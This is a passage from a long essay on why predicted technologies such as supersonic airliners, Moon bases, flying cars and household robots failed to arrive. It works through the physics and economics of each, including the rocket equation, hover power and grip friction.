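where $W$ is the aircraft's weight per seat and $\eta$ is the share of the fuel's energy that the engines turn into useful work. Shock waves reduced Concorde's lift-to-drag ratio at Mach 2 to about 7.4, compared with roughly 17 for a Boeing 747. Concorde was also heavier for its capacity. It weighed 185 tonnes at take-off with 100 seats, or 1.85 tonnes a seat. NASA's *Research and Development Contributions to Aviation Progress* gives an early 747 a maximum weight of 775,000 pounds and at least 374 passengers, which is 0.94 tonnes a seat. Concorde's engines were actually more efficient in cruise, at about 40% against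 30%. Putting these together, Concorde needed about 3.4 times as much fuel per seat.

Concorde's manufacturers had predicted a market for about 350 aircraft, and airlines took out options on more than seventy. The manufacturers built 20, of which 14 entered service, all with the British and French national airlines. Congress ended the American competitor in 1971 by cutting off its funding, and the Soviet Tu-144 made only 55 passenger flights. Concorde carried passengers from 1976 until 2003.

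The effect of fuel costs is hard to separate from that of the sonic boom, the bang people on the ground hear when a supersonic aircraft's shock waves pass over them. In 1964 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) arranged six months of supersonic flights over Oklahoma City, and about a quarter of the residents surveyed said they could never learn to live with the booms. The FAA banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973. *U.S. Paves Way for Supersonic Flight Over Land* (Maharishi, 2026) attributes the ban to such surveys. The ban removed many routes where airlines might have used Concorde. But Pan Am and TWA had already given up their options to buy Concorde in January 1973, a few months before the ban took effect and before the oil crisis, although they knew that restrictions were likely. Flights over the ocean stayed legal, but demand for them never justified building more aircraft.

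On 2 July 2026, the FAA proposed ending the ban. Civil aircraft could exceed Mach 1 over land if the pressure of the boom at the surface was no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot, compared with about 2 for Concorde. National Law Review's *FAA Proposes to End Ban on Overland Supersonic Flights* (2026) notes that the FAA calls this the first of several steps, and that the public could comment until 17 August. The limit also covers secondary booms, which bend or bounce in the atmosphere before reaching the ground, as Mondaq's *Enabling Supersonic Flight Over Land* (2026) explains. According to Free Times' *FAA Moves to Lift 53-Year-Old Ban on Supersonic Flights Over Land* (2026), rules on take-off and landing noise still have to follow, and the agency wants to finish both sets by mid-2027. The House of Representatives passed a bill with the same aim in March 2026, but the Senate had not yet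 voted on it when the FAA published its proposal.

The proposal relies largely on a technique called Mach cutoff. Sound travels faster in the warm air near the ground than in the cold air at cruising height, so a boom bends upwards as it descends. If the aircraft flies slowly enough, the boom turns back before it reaches the ground. In still air the limit is roughly the speed of sound at ground level, about 760 mph, which is Mach 1.15 at cruising height. Boom Supersonic demonstrated the technique with its small XB-1 aircraft in February 2025.

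An ordinary airliner cruises at about 560 mph, so flying at Mach cutoff would save a little over an hour between New York and Los Angeles. The aircraft would also be flying just above Mach 1, where Martino said that drag made flying uneconomic. Maharishi mentions three-hour flights from New York to London, but Concorde flew that route in about three and a half hours while the ban was in force, because the route is nearly all ocean. Boom's planned airliner, Overture, has not flown yet. If it succeeds on ocean routes, better engines and lighter materials will probably have mattered more than the new rule.

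Airliners kept improving in other ways. Martino pointed out that their payload multiplied by their cruising speed kept rising steadily through the 1960s, while their top speed hardly changed. A forecaster who had plotted this measure instead of speed would have had a better idea of what airlines wanted to buy.

### Getting to orbit

A rocket moves by throwing propellant backwards. If the exhaust leaves at speed $v_e$ relative to the rocket, burning a small mass $dm$ of propellant raises the speed of a rocket of mass $m$ by $v_e\,dm/m$. Adding up these steps gives the rocket equation:

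$$\Delta v = v_e \ln\frac{m_0}{m_1}, \quad \text{so} \quad \frac{m_0}{m_1} = e^{\Delta v / v_e}$$

Here $\Delta v$ is the total gain in speed, $m_0$ is the mass at lift-off and $m_1$ is the mass when the propellant has run out.

An object in low orbit moves at about 7.8 kilometres a second. Gravity and air resistance cost a rocket another 1.6 or so on the way up, which makes 9.4. The exhaust of an engine that burns kerosene and oxygen leaves at about 3.3 kilometres a second, so

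$$\frac{m_0}{m_1} = e^{9.4/3.3} \approx 17$$

Propellant must make up about 94% of the rocket's mass at lift-off. The remaining 6% must include the tanks, engines and payload. Hydrogen fuel produces a faster exhaust, at about 4.4 kilometres a second, which reduces the propellant share to about 88%, but hydrogen needs much bigger tanks.

Engineers get round this by building rockets in stages and dropping each stage when it is empty. The Saturn V that launched Apollo weighed nearly 3,000 tonnes, and only the command module, at about 5 tonnes, returned to Earth. The equation also shows why chemical rockets could not keep doubling in speed. Doubling $\Delta v$ squares the mass ratio, so a ratio of 17 becomes about 300, and another doubling makes it nearly 90,000.

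The energy required is surprisingly small. A kilogram in low orbit has a kinetic energy of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}v^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(7{,}800)^2 \approx 30\ \text{megajoules} \approx 8.5\ \text{kilowatt-hours}$$

Lifting a kilogram 400 kilometres adds about one kilowatt-hour to the energy needed to reach orbital speed, for a total of 9.5. That much electricity costs \$1.70 at the American household price of 18 cents per kilowatt-hour. Customers have usually paid thousands of dollars to put a kilogram in orbit. Rockets waste most of their energy, but the propellant for a Falcon 9, SpaceX's main rocket, still costs only a few hundred thousand dollars, less than 1% of the price of a launch.

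Cheaper energy would therefore have made almost no difference to the cost of spaceflight, although Hall's chart lists spaceflight as an energy-intensive failure. Hall's argument about compact energy is stronger. A nuclear rocket with exhaust at 8 kilometres a second could reach orbit with a mass ratio of only about 3. But it would have to lift a heavy reactor through the atmosphere, which would raise the same worries about shielding and crashes that helped keep the nuclear bomber on the ground.

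### Launch prices before and after reusable rockets

Propellant is cheap, so the obvious way to cut the price of a launch is to reuse the hardware. NASA tried this with the space shuttle. In 1972 it forecast that each flight would cost \$10.5 million and carry up to 29.5 tonnes of cargo, or about \$360 a kilogram (roughly \$2,800 in today's money). It planned on dozens of flights a year.

The shuttle never flew more than nine times in a year. The orbiter came back, but it needed months of work between flights, and each launch discarded the large external tank. Harry Jones, an engineer at NASA, calculated in 2018 that the shuttle had cost about \$54,500 to launch a kilogram, compared with an average of \$18,500 for all launches between 1970 and 2000. Reusing a vehicle saves money only if it can fly often and needs little repair, and NASA had assumed both.

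SpaceX first landed a Falcon 9 booster after an orbital launch in December 2015 and reused one in 2017. It now charges a little over \$70 million for a launch that can carry about 17.5 tonnes to low orbit if the booster returns, or just over \$4,000 a kilogram. The often-quoted figure of about \$2,700 a kilogram comes from dividing an older price by the larger payload that the rocket can carry only if SpaceX discards the booster.

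Much of the fall in price came before reuse. In 2013 SpaceX advertised a Falcon 9 at \$56.5 million for about 13 tonnes, or \$4,300 a kilogram, so the price has since fallen by only about a third after inflation. SpaceX had already undercut other rockets with a simpler design and cheaper manufacturing. Reuse cut the company's costs and let it launch more than 160 times in 2025, but with few competitors, it has had little reason to pass all of the savings on to customers. SpaceX intends to recover both stages of its much larger Starship, and enthusiasts expect prices of a few hundred dollars a kilogram or less. This might happen, but it depends on rapid, cheap turnaround, as NASA's forecast for the shuttle did.

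### Moon bases and Mars colonies

Most of the predictions of space settlement, including those of RAND's panel, Clarke and Asimov, came from the years when NASA's budget was rising fastest. Asimov, who also predicted Moon colonies, expected people to be planning colonies on Mars by 2014, according to Scientific American. In 1963, Brigadier General Irving Branch of the Air Force predicted that researchers would heavily populate the Moon and Mars by 2063, according to Gizmodo's *Air Force Predictions for 2063 (1963)*. Stine's article included a drawing from the Martin Company, an aircraft and missile maker, of a couple dining in a lunar colony overlooking a swimming pool and a golf area. Sullivan notes approvingly that the drawing had no date.

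Some spaceflight plans were quite detailed. *The Province of All Mankind*, a history of American space policy, describes Project Horizon, the US Army's 1959 proposal for a Moon base with up to twelve men. The Army estimated that construction could begin in 1964, take as little as two years, and cost about \$6 billion. Apollo cost about \$25 billion and landed twelve men, two at a time, for no more than three days per visit.

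NASA received about 0.1% of federal spending in 1958 and 4.4% in 1966. At that rate of growth it would have absorbed the whole federal budget by about 1973, so its share had to stop rising soon. The share had fallen to 2.3% by 1969, the year of the first Moon landing, and to 1% by 1975. It is now about 0.35%. If NASA still had its 1966 share, it would receive around \$300 billion a year instead of about \$25 billion.

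A post on Slate Star Codex Abridged argues that the predicted colonies don't exist because hardly anybody did the work. People predict that fifty years of hard work will produce something impressive, then look for someone to blame when it doesn't appear. This is fair for lunar colonies, since no government has tried to build one. But governments kept spending on spaceflight, and the United States spent roughly \$200 billion on the shuttle alone. They never chose a Moon base partly because each tonne of it would have been so expensive.

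Twelve people on the Moon who recycle nothing would need about 5 kilograms each of food, water and oxygen a day, or 22 tonnes a year in total. By the rocket equation, landing a tonne on the Moon requires at least four tonnes in low Earth orbit, and more once the lander's tanks and engines are included. At Jones's average price for 1970 to 2000, launching these supplies would have cost at least \$1.6 billion a year. That was about a tenth of NASA's budget at its low point in the mid-1970s, in dollars of the same year, and it excludes the cost of building the base, the landers and the crew's own flights.

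The reasons for going into space had weakened too. The United States had beaten the Soviet Union to the Moon, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned military bases there. *The Province of All Mankind* argues that political and ethical objections did as much as cost and technology to stop the military projects, and adds that Earth remained the cheapest place to launch nuclear weapons. Settlements therefore had no one to pay for them and no affordable means of supply. A strong enough motive could have justified the expense, as it had for Apollo, but only while that motive lasted.

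At today's Falcon 9 price, launching the same supplies would cost about \$360 million a year, between 1% and 2% of NASA's budget. Launch costs no longer rule out a small base, though the landers and habitats would still cost far more than the launches. OPB's *Artemis II astronauts return from moon with a splashdown* (2026) calls the April flight the first major step towards a sustainable base. The crew did not land on the Moon or orbit it.

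## Flying cars and the limits that combined against them

Flying cars are easier to study than Moon bases because engineers had a working flying car by 1936. Nobody has built a Moon base, so any explanation for its absence is partly a guess. People still disagree about why hardly anybody owns a flying car, but several limits seem to have acted together, so that a design that avoided one ran into another.

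### From the autogyro to the Aerocar

Hall traces the flying car to 1933 and the Pitcairn PA-22, which he says could fold its rotor blades, drive on the streets and park in a garage. The PA-22 was an autogyro, an aircraft with a propeller that pulls it forward and a rotor that spins freely in the passing air to provide lift. It flew and its blades folded, but the model that could drive on roads was its successor, the AC-35. American Heritage's *An Airplane In Every Garage* describes how a test pilot landed an AC-35 in a small park in central Washington in August 1936, folded back the blades and drove to the Commerce Department.

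The AC-35 autogiro could take off in 173 feet, but it drove at 25 mph on streets and cost \$12,500, according to the National Air and Space Museum's *Autogiro Company of America AC-35*. That price was several times an average family's yearly income. The government had hoped for a \$700 aircraft, which the industry thought absurd because the metal alone would have cost \$360. Smithsonian magazine's *Ideas That Defy* attributes the lack of buyers to the price and the Second World War.

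Expectations rose again after the war. In 1945 the *Saturday Evening Post* forecast between 3 and 15 million personal aircraft, and the Civil Aeronautics Administration (CAA), which regulated flying, forecast between 400,000 and 2 million within ten years. Americans bought 33,254 in 1946. Sales halved in 1947 and again in 1948, although *American Heritage* notes that household appliances were still selling well. Hall puts the American fleet today at about 200,000 aircraft of all kinds, half the CAA's lowest forecast for the mid-1950s.

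In February 1951 *Popular Mechanics* showed a man pushing a two-seat helicopter into his suburban garage. The magazine reported that almost anybody could learn to fly it in two hours, and the helicopter's inventor, Stanley Hiller, said that a pilot in trouble could stop in mid-air and think. Turchin, in *It's tough to make predictions, especially about the future*, quotes the magazine's promise of "quiet, efficient ramjets" to turn the rotor. A ramjet has no compressor, so it relies on its own speed to squeeze the incoming air. Hiller put one at the tip of each blade, and blade tips have to stay below the speed of sound. At Mach number $M$, the largest share of the fuel's heat that a ramjet can turn into work is

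$$\eta = \frac{0.2M^2}{1 + 0.2M^2}$$

which is only 9% at Mach 0.7. An ordinary piston engine manages 25% or more. Hiller did build the helicopter, but it was extremely loud and emptied its tank in about half an hour. The promise of efficiency was one that a short calculation could have ruled out in 1951.

Moulton Taylor, an engineer in Washington state, had a more practical design. His Aerocar, which first flew in 1949, was a small car with a detachable tail and wings that it could tow like a trailer. According to the Museum of Flight's *Taylor Aerocar III*, the conversion took less than 15 minutes. The CAA certified the Aerocar in December 1956, but Taylor built only six.

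### The power needed to hover

A helicopter stays up by pushing air downwards. If air of density $\rho$ passes through a rotor of area $A$ at speed $v$, theory says that it ends up moving at $2v$ further down. The mass of air passing each second is $\rho A v$, so the thrust is $T = 2\rho A v^2$. The power is thrust times speed, $P = Tv$, and eliminating $v$ gives

$$P = \frac{T^{3/2}}{\sqrt{2\rho A}}$$

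This is the least power that any hovering machine can use, whatever its engine. A craft of one tonne needs a thrust of 9,810 newtons. With a helicopter's rotor, 10 metres across and 79 square metres in area, it needs

$$P = \frac{9{,}810^{3/2}}{\sqrt{2 \times 1.225 \times 79}} \approx 70\ \text{kilowatts}$$

If the rotors have to fit within about 3 square metres, roughly the space available on a car, the same craft needs about 360 kilowatts, compared with about 16 for an ordinary car at 110 kilometres an hour.

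Real rotors need more power to hover than ideal ones. *Noise-Aware and Equitable Urban Air Traffic Management* (2024) estimates 362 kilowatts for a craft of 1,800 kilograms with about 30 square metres of rotor, compared with an ideal of 272. (The paper states an efficiency of 70%, but its result corresponds to 75%.) It allows one minute of hovering per trip, which takes 6 kilowatt-hours, enough to drive an electric car about 20 miles.

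Batteries make the problem harder because they are heavy, and the power needed to hover rises faster than weight. *The Feasibility of Electric Air Taxis* (2023) gives a range of 150 to 350 watt-hours per kilogram for lithium-ion batteries. If batteries storing 250 watt-hours per kilogram made up 300 kilograms of the one-tonne craft, and its rotors were 75% efficient, it could hover for about 48 minutes with the helicopter's rotor but only 9 minutes with the small ones.

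Small rotors also produce more wind and noise for people nearby. The air under the large rotor reaches about 14 metres a second, while under the small ones it reaches 73, or more than 160 mph, as fast as the wind in a Category 5 hurricane. Noise rises steeply with blade-tip speed, and a small rotor needs faster tips or more blades to produce the same lift. A large rotor is quieter and needs less power, but it is too big for a driveway.

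### Runways and driveways

The Aerocar avoided all this by using wings. It could fly about 300 miles on 23.5 gallons of petrol, or about 13 miles to the gallon, close to what American cars of the 1950s got on the road. So a flying car did not have to use much more energy than an ordinary one. But it needed an airfield, and getting to one took time.

If a trip by air loses a fixed time $t_0$ on the ground, flying is quicker than driving only beyond a distance of

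$$D = \frac{t_0}{1/v_c - 1/v_a}$$

where $v_c$ is the average speed by road and $v_a$ the speed in the air. Suppose an Aerocar owner loses 45 minutes in all to converting the vehicle, checking it and driving to and from airfields. With 50 mph by road and 100 mph in the air, flying saves time only on trips of more than 75 miles. About 95% of American car trips are shorter than 30. A machine that took off from the driveway and lost only five minutes would be quicker beyond about 8 miles, but it would have to hover, with all the power, noise and wind that this involves.

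The rest of the design had the same conflict. As American Heritage explains, a clutch, a transmission and brakes made the vehicle a worse aircraft, and a light body with small wheels made it a worse car. Specialised vehicles performed better than the hybrid both on the road and in the air. For the power company in the first section, removing one limit let output rise until it reached the next. Removing one limit on a flying car often tightened another, so steady progress in engines or materials didn't bring a practical flying car steadily closer.

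### Pilots, accidents and traffic

Some designers tried to make flying as simple as driving. The Ercoupe, a two-seater that the government engineer Fred Weick developed in the 1930s, was almost impossible to put into a spin and had no rudder pedals. The pilot turned a wheel and the aircraft banked by itself. Beginners loved it, and after the war Macy's sold it in its New York store. But this control system didn't last. If a gust lifted one wing near the ground, the pilot could not level the aircraft without also turning it, which could be fatal.

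A private pilot's licence in the United States still requires at least 40 hours of flying, and most people take longer. Hall bought an aeroplane and then an autogyro to find out how hard flying is. He calls it "a non-trivial skill" but thinks a substantial fraction of people could learn. These new pilots would also have to be much safer than today's private pilots. Private and business flying in the United States, excluding airlines, has about one fatal accident per 100,000 hours, and in 1960 the rate was more than three times as high. At 130 mph, today's rate works out to roughly 13 deaths per 100 million miles, about ten times the rate on the roads. If Americans made a tenth of their car journeys by air at that rate, about 40,000 more people would die each year, roughly doubling traffic deaths.

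Hall considers designing the vehicle one of the easier parts and expects air traffic control to be harder. At busy times, about 5,000 aircraft are in the air over the United States. If one car in a hundred could fly, and a tenth of those were in the air at once, they would add about 300,000 more. Human controllers couldn't direct that many aircraft by radio. The Geography of Transport Systems' *The Flying Car Concept, 1951* describes flying cars as feasible but unlikely to spread without nearly complete automation, which nobody could have supplied in the 1950s.

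### Why the Aerocar never reached production

Records of the Aerocar alone offer several explanations for its failure. The archive of the Museum of Flight in Seattle attributes the failure to the difficulty of meeting the rules for both aircraft and cars. Hagley, a museum and library of business history in Delaware, suggests weak demand. The manufacturer Ling-Temco-Vought agreed to produce the Aerocar if Taylor could find 500 buyers in advance, and he found about half that number. Taylor blamed the manufacturer. According to the encyclopedia article *Aerocar International*, he said it kept \$278,000 of his customers' deposits, and he spent two years suing to get the money back.

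Accounts also differ on why Ford never built the Aerocar. Cipalla (2019) reports in *The Aerocar, a combination car and plane, makes its first public flight* that Ford studied the market in 1970 and expected sales of about 25,000 a year. It declined because of new safety and environmental rules, and because it worried about thousands of ordinary people taking off over cities. In Hall's version, quoted by Astral Codex Ten, the talks were still serious in 1975 and federal agencies ended them. Taylor claimed officials were afraid that everybody would buy an Aerocar and that they could not handle the traffic. He was explaining why others had rejected his own invention, so his claim needs some caution. The sales Ford expected would have more than tripled American production of light aircraft, but they equaled only about 0.3% of the cars Americans bought each year.

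The cost of regulation also depends on demand. If each vehicle costs $c$ to make and certification costs a fixed sum $F$, a company that sells $n$ vehicles has to charge at least

$$p = c + \frac{F}{n}$$

Cipalla says that certifying the Aerocar took nearly eight years, some 700 hours of flying and about \$750,000. Spread over six Aerocars, that is \$125,000 each. Spread over an order of 500, it is \$1,500 each, and over one year of Ford's expected sales, \$30. The Aerocar's price was about \$12,000, so on an order of 500 even free certification would have lowered it by only an eighth. For \$12,000, a buyer in 1951 could have bought the cheapest light aircraft, at about \$5,000, and several new cars. The delay may have hurt Taylor more than the expense, since the public had largely lost its enthusiasm for private flying by the time he got his certificate.

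### Regulation, demand or danger

Hall claims there is "no technological or economic reason" for the absence of flying cars. He blames regulation, lawsuits against manufacturers, and a culture that turned against powerful machines. Astral Codex Ten lists several of his cases. Robert Fulton, whose flying car inspired Taylor's, lost his backers because of the seemingly endless expense of meeting government production standards. During the war the government took over Harold Pitcairn's rotor patents and promised to return them, but did not. He spent the rest of his life in court, and the case was decided in his favour 17 years after his death.

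The price of ordinary light aircraft supports Hall's argument. Cessna sold its four-seat 172 for about \$9,000 in 1956, or a little over \$100,000 in today's money. A new 172 costs more than \$400,000, and though it has a better engine and much better instruments, it is recognisably the same aircraft. Some of that increase comes from low production volumes. Regulation and lawsuits may have reduced those volumes, so the causes are hard to separate.

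Noah Smith, writing in Asia Times, thinks Hall pays too much attention to supply. He argues that cars are cheaper and easier to park for short trips, while airliners work well for long ones. That leaves journeys of about 150 to 500 miles (he had a chatbot work out the travel times), which few people make often enough to justify owning an aircraft. Communication has also replaced some travel. Smith cites figures showing that young Americans travelled less than half as far per day in 2022 as two decades earlier, though the pandemic was probably still affecting travel habits.

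Hall replies that new destinations would appear once people could reach them. Smith answers that nobody will build them before there are enough flying cars, and that they would have to draw customers away from places closer to home. The history of the car partly supports Hall. A survey of trips in 1900 would have found very few daily journeys of twenty miles, and it would have underestimated how much people would use cars, because suburbs grew up around them. Today's trips are therefore poor evidence of how people would use a cheap flying car, but they are fairly good evidence of whether people would buy an expensive one.

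In a review of Hall's book, the blogger Jake Seliger offers a simpler answer, that flying is hard, uses a lot of energy and is catastrophic when it goes wrong. He accepts that something may have blocked the normal flow of experiments, but suspects that the obstacles were fundamental. A helicopter service in New York illustrates the danger. In 1965 it began carrying passengers from the roof of the Pan Am Building in Manhattan to the airports. In May 1977 the landing gear of a parked helicopter collapsed while its rotor was turning. The blades killed four people on the roof, a piece of one killed a woman on the street below, and the rooftop service never resumed.

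Seliger's point about energy is weaker for longer trips. *Role of flying cars in sustainable mobility* (2019) modelled electric aircraft that take off vertically and cruise on wings. Over 100 kilometres with only a pilot on board, the aircraft emitted 35% less than a petrol car with one occupant and 28% more than an electric car. With three passengers, it emitted slightly less per person than an electric car with average occupancy. On trips of less than about 35 kilometres, take-off and climb made flying worse than driving. These are results from a model, but they suggest that energy mainly rules out the short trips that people make most often.

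### Evidence that could separate them

Relaxing the rules has not made private flying common, which suggests that legal restrictions were not the main limit. In 1994 Congress protected American manufacturers from most lawsuits over light aircraft more than 18 years old. Shipments had fallen from nearly 18,000 in 1978 to fewer than 1,000 in 1994, and they recovered to about 2,800 by 2000. The recovery suggests that liability had done real damage, but shipments were still less than a sixth of their peak. Sales had also collapsed in 1947 and 1948, decades before the wave of lawsuits. Since 1982 Americans have been able to fly very light single-seat aircraft away from towns without a pilot's licence or aircraft certification, but only a small number of enthusiasts do. This is a limited test, because such aircraft are slow and can't carry a passenger.

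Alaska has about six times as many pilots per person as the rest of the United States, with the same federal regulations but few roads. American Heritage also describes Casa de Aero, a village forty miles from Chicago whose residents were mostly airline pilots. They had the skill and money to fly privately, and they kept aircraft in attached garages, taxied to a shared runway and flew to work at O'Hare airport. These examples suggest that private flying is useful to people who can do it easily, and that regulation alone doesn't explain why other people don't fly.

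A better test is now under way. In July 2025 the FAA announced rules that let manufacturers sell larger and faster light aircraft, with up to four seats, without the usual full certification. The part that covers new aircraft took effect in July 2026. If Hall is right, prices should fall substantially over the next several years and many more people should fly. If prices fall and sales barely change, Smith's explanation will look more plausible. If sales rise and the accident rate doesn't change, Seliger's objection will matter most.

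### Electric vertical take-off aircraft

Electric motors and computers have removed some of the older difficulties. The motors are light and simple enough for a designer to use many small rotors, so the failure of one need not cause a crash, and computers can do most of the flying. The table gives the manufacturers' own figures for range.

| Aircraft | People on board | Range | Price | Permission |
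|---|---|---|---|---|
| EHang EH216-S (China) | 2 passengers, no pilot | 19 miles | about \$330,000 in China | Chinese type certificate, 2023 |
| Joby S4 (US) | Pilot and 4 passengers | 100 miles | intended for taxi services | no FAA type certificate at the end of 2025 |
| Pivotal Helix (US) | 1 | 20 miles | from \$190,000 | none required, as an ultralight |
| Alef Model A (US) | up to 2 | 110 miles | about \$300,000 | test flights only at the end of 2025 |

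China has gone furthest in permitting flying cars. In March 2025 it certified two operators to carry paying passengers in EHang's pilotless aircraft, mainly on short sightseeing flights. Smith calls this a niche form of transport, authorised at only a few places, and observes that China seems in no hurry to offer flying cars to everyone. But the government officially promotes what it calls the "low-altitude economy", so it would be hard to blame slow growth there on a cultural dislike of powerful machines.

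In October 2024, the US FAA issued rules for training pilots and operating aircraft of this type, its first new category of civil aircraft since the helicopter. Neither Joby nor its main rival, Archer, had the certificate needed for ordinary commercial service by the end of 2025. Both companies plan to run air taxis with professional pilots. This avoids the problems of private ownership, training and parking, but passengers would again have to travel to and from a landing site.

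Several European companies ran out of money first. Volocopter planned to carry passengers during the 2024 Paris Olympics but was not certified in time, and it filed for insolvency that December. Lilium filed in October 2024, after raising more than a billion dollars, and again in February 2025. Its aircraft used many small fans instead of large rotors, which made it compact but meant it needed exceptionally high power to hover. Airbus paused its project in January 2025, saying batteries were not yet good enough.

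Few of these aircraft can drive on roads. Alef's Model A is an exception, with rotors hidden inside a body shaped like a car. The NESS (2025), a sceptics' society in New England, welcomed it as a proof of concept but doubted that it would change commuting, because nobody would choose to use it as a car. Alef plans to sell the Model A as a low-speed vehicle, a class that US rules limit to 25 mph. The AC-35 reached the same speed on the streets of Washington in 1936.

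## Household robots and the difficulty of movement

The difficulty in building a household robot was getting a machine to see, reach and grip in a room that nobody had arranged for it. The robot did not need a runway or a compact reactor, and plenty of people would have bought one. A speaker at a robotics workshop, in a talk reprinted in Caltech's *Speaking . . . Robotics*, pointed out that it would hardly put anyone out of work, because domestic servants were disappearing anyway and people did not want to do the housework themselves.

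### The predictions and their dates

Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, made the boldest prediction. In *The shape of automation for men and management* (Simon, 1965), he wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". The entry *simon-1965* in AGIRecord, an online collection of AI forecasts, therefore gives the deadline as 1985. Much of the book reprints essays from 1960, so the deadline may have been 1980, but no machine came close by either date.

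Simon had been confident since at least 1957, when he said in a talk that the world already had machines "that think, that learn, and that create" (quoted in Open Philanthropy 2016). Open Philanthropy also cites a historian's account that most early researchers expected to find out how people think within a matter of years.

People who quote Simon's prediction usually leave out his argument, in the same essays, that humans would keep their advantage longest in work that needs flexible use of the senses, hands and legs in rough surroundings. He expected engineers to automate thinking well before physical movement. He got the order right but misjudged how long both would take.

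Meredith Thring, a British engineering professor, built a working model of a table-clearing robot. Cyberneticzoo's *1962 – Table-Clearing Robot* describes the model, which had one light sensor and two touch sensors. It found a mug with a photoelectric eye, closed a mechanical hand on it until pressure sensors stopped the grip, and moved the mug out of the way on a turntable. In 1964 Thring wrote that researchers had at least the beginnings of a solution to every problem a domestic robot posed, and that a strong research programme could produce one in ten years.

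Two years later the BBC programme *Tomorrow's World* showed his "Able Mabel", which was supposed to run baths, make beds and lay out clothes by 1976. Bartneck (2022) says the BBC put the cost of creating it at £1 million, very roughly £16 million today. The machine on screen was a prop. According to Cyberneticzoo's *1966 – Able Mabel*, a hidden operator seems to have worked the arms, and the film was run backwards so that the robot appeared to plug itself in accurately. A shortage of money in the 1960s was not the main obstacle, although Thring could fairly have said that nobody paid for his programme. Investors have since spent billions of dollars on the problem.

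RAND's prediction is harder to date than most accounts suggest. Gordon and Helmer asked their automation panel about a single item that combined refuse collection, sewer inspection and robots as "household slaves". Their chart is ordered by median date, and the item's position implies a date somewhere between 1979 and 2010. Their summary lists "menial robot services" under 2000, but mentions household robots only among things that seemed conceivable by 2100. The panel also expected these robot services slightly earlier than a machine that could read an IQ test and score above 150. AI models now answer many questions of that kind, while robots that do general housework are still rare. The panel also considered ten possible remedies for unemployment, and rated a law to protect household and service jobs from automation the least desirable and least likely.

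Asimov was more cautious about robots than the others. He imagined a robot housemaid as a star exhibit at the 2014 fair, "large, clumsy, slow-moving" but able to pick things up, clean, and sort rubbish from belongings. But in the same essay he predicted that machines would do nearly all routine jobs better than people by then. He had seen that an IBM computer at the 1964 fair could translate Russian, and asked what machines that smart might lead to in fifty years. His housemaid turned out to be a good guess. In 2010 a robot at the University of California, Berkeley, folded 50 out of 50 towels, taking about 25 minutes for each.

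### Why factory arms were a poor guide

People in the 1960s could also see real robots at work. The first Unimate, a hydraulic arm weighing nearly two tonnes, started work at a General Motors plant in New Jersey in 1961. It took hot castings out of a machine and dropped them into cooling liquid, a job that workers were glad to lose, according to The American Interest's *Lessons from the First Automation Crisis* (2020). To program it, an operator moved the arm through the job once while a magnetic drum recorded its position at each stop. The arm then returned to those positions thousands of times.

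This worked because every casting had the same shape and appeared in the same place, so the arm did not have to find the part or work out which way round it was. If a casting had been missing, the arm would have made the same motions with nothing in its grip. A few years later, a Unimate opened and poured a can of beer for the television host Johnny Carson. Somebody had presumably put the can and the glass exactly where the program needed them, but viewers could easily imagine the robot doing the same in their kitchens.

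Twenty years after the first Unimate, Ayres (1981) found that industrial robots were still doing only repetitive tasks such as spot welding, spray painting and loading machines. They worked in places where managers could engineer out "practically all of the variability and decision making". He expected the next generation, with cameras and better feedback, to manage less orderly conditions. Hunt and Hunt, who studied the effect of robots on jobs, complained of media hyperbole and called robots one more piece of automated equipment. But according to Smithsonian Magazine's *My Robot Helper of Tomorrow*, the spread of industrial robots in the 1980s, especially in Japan, led people to believe that domestic robots would soon follow.

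Designers had already tried to bring the factory into the home. Atkinson (2016), in *At the push of a button*, describes the Miracle Kitchen, a mock-up that RCA and Whirlpool exhibited from 1956. Its dishwasher followed tracks under the floor to the table, collected the dirty plates and took them away to wash. The kitchen also had a robot that vacuumed and washed the floor. People operated all of it by hand or by remote control.

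This approach partly succeeded with the automatic dishwasher, which *Here Come the Robots*, a 1950 newspaper article, already counted as a robot. A dishwasher solves the problem much as a factory does. It holds the plates in fixed racks inside a closed box, so it needs no information about where they are. The owner still has to load it, which requires eyes and hands.

### Picking up an unfamiliar cup

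Suppose a robot has to take a cup that it has never handled from a cluttered table. It must first work out where the cup is. With two cameras a distance $B$ apart, a point on the cup appears $d$ pixels further to one side in one image than in the other. Its distance is

$$Z = \frac{fB}{d}, \quad \text{so a matching error } \delta d \text{ gives} \quad \delta Z \approx \frac{Z^2}{fB}\,\delta d$$

where $f$ is the focal length of the lens in pixels. With $f = 600$, cameras 6 centimetres apart and an error of half a pixel, the distance is wrong by about 1.4 centimetres at one metre, and by 3 or 4 millimetres at half a metre. That assumes the software can match the points at all. A plain white cup offers few features to match, and through a clear glass the cameras may measure the distance to whatever is behind it.

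The robot also needs the cup's pose, which consists of three numbers for position and three for orientation. In a factory, a clamp fixes all six in advance. With a familiar object, software can find them by fitting a stored model of the shape to the image. An unfamiliar cup has no stored model, and the cameras record only the side that faces them. The handle may be at the back, and the cup may be full.

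Next the robot has to move its hand to the cup without knocking anything over. An arm with seven joints can usually reach the same point in many ways, and in some of them its elbow would hit the teapot. Testing 100 positions for each joint would mean checking $100^7$, or 100 trillion, combinations. In the 1990s researchers found that a program could test a few thousand combinations at random and connect the safe ones into a path. Planning the movement is now one of the easier steps, as long as the measurements of the obstacles are right.

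When the fingers touch the cup, small errors in position turn into forces. An arm that holds its position stiffly pushes back with a force $F = ke$, where $e$ is the error and $k$ is the stiffness. For an industrial arm $k$ might be 100 newtons per millimetre, so an error of 2 millimetres produces 200 newtons, the weight of 20 kilograms. Engineers can make the arm softer, but then it positions its hand less accurately. The grip itself must satisfy

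$$2\mu N \ge mg$$

where $N$ is the force from each of two fingers, $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction, $m$ is the cup's mass and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. For a cup of 400 grams and $\mu = 0.5$, each finger has to press with about 4 newtons. If the cup is wet and $\mu$ falls to 0.2, it takes about 10, which might crush a paper cup. The cameras can't measure the friction or the weight, so the robot has to guess them or find out by touch.

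People adjust their grip by feel. In the 1980s the Swedish physiologists Roland Johansson and Göran Westling found that people grip an object only slightly harder than they need to, and tighten their grip within about 75 milliseconds if it starts to slip. Even an object in free fall would drop less than 3 centimetres in that time. If a robot took half a second to react, a cup could fall 1.2 metres, far enough to hit the floor.

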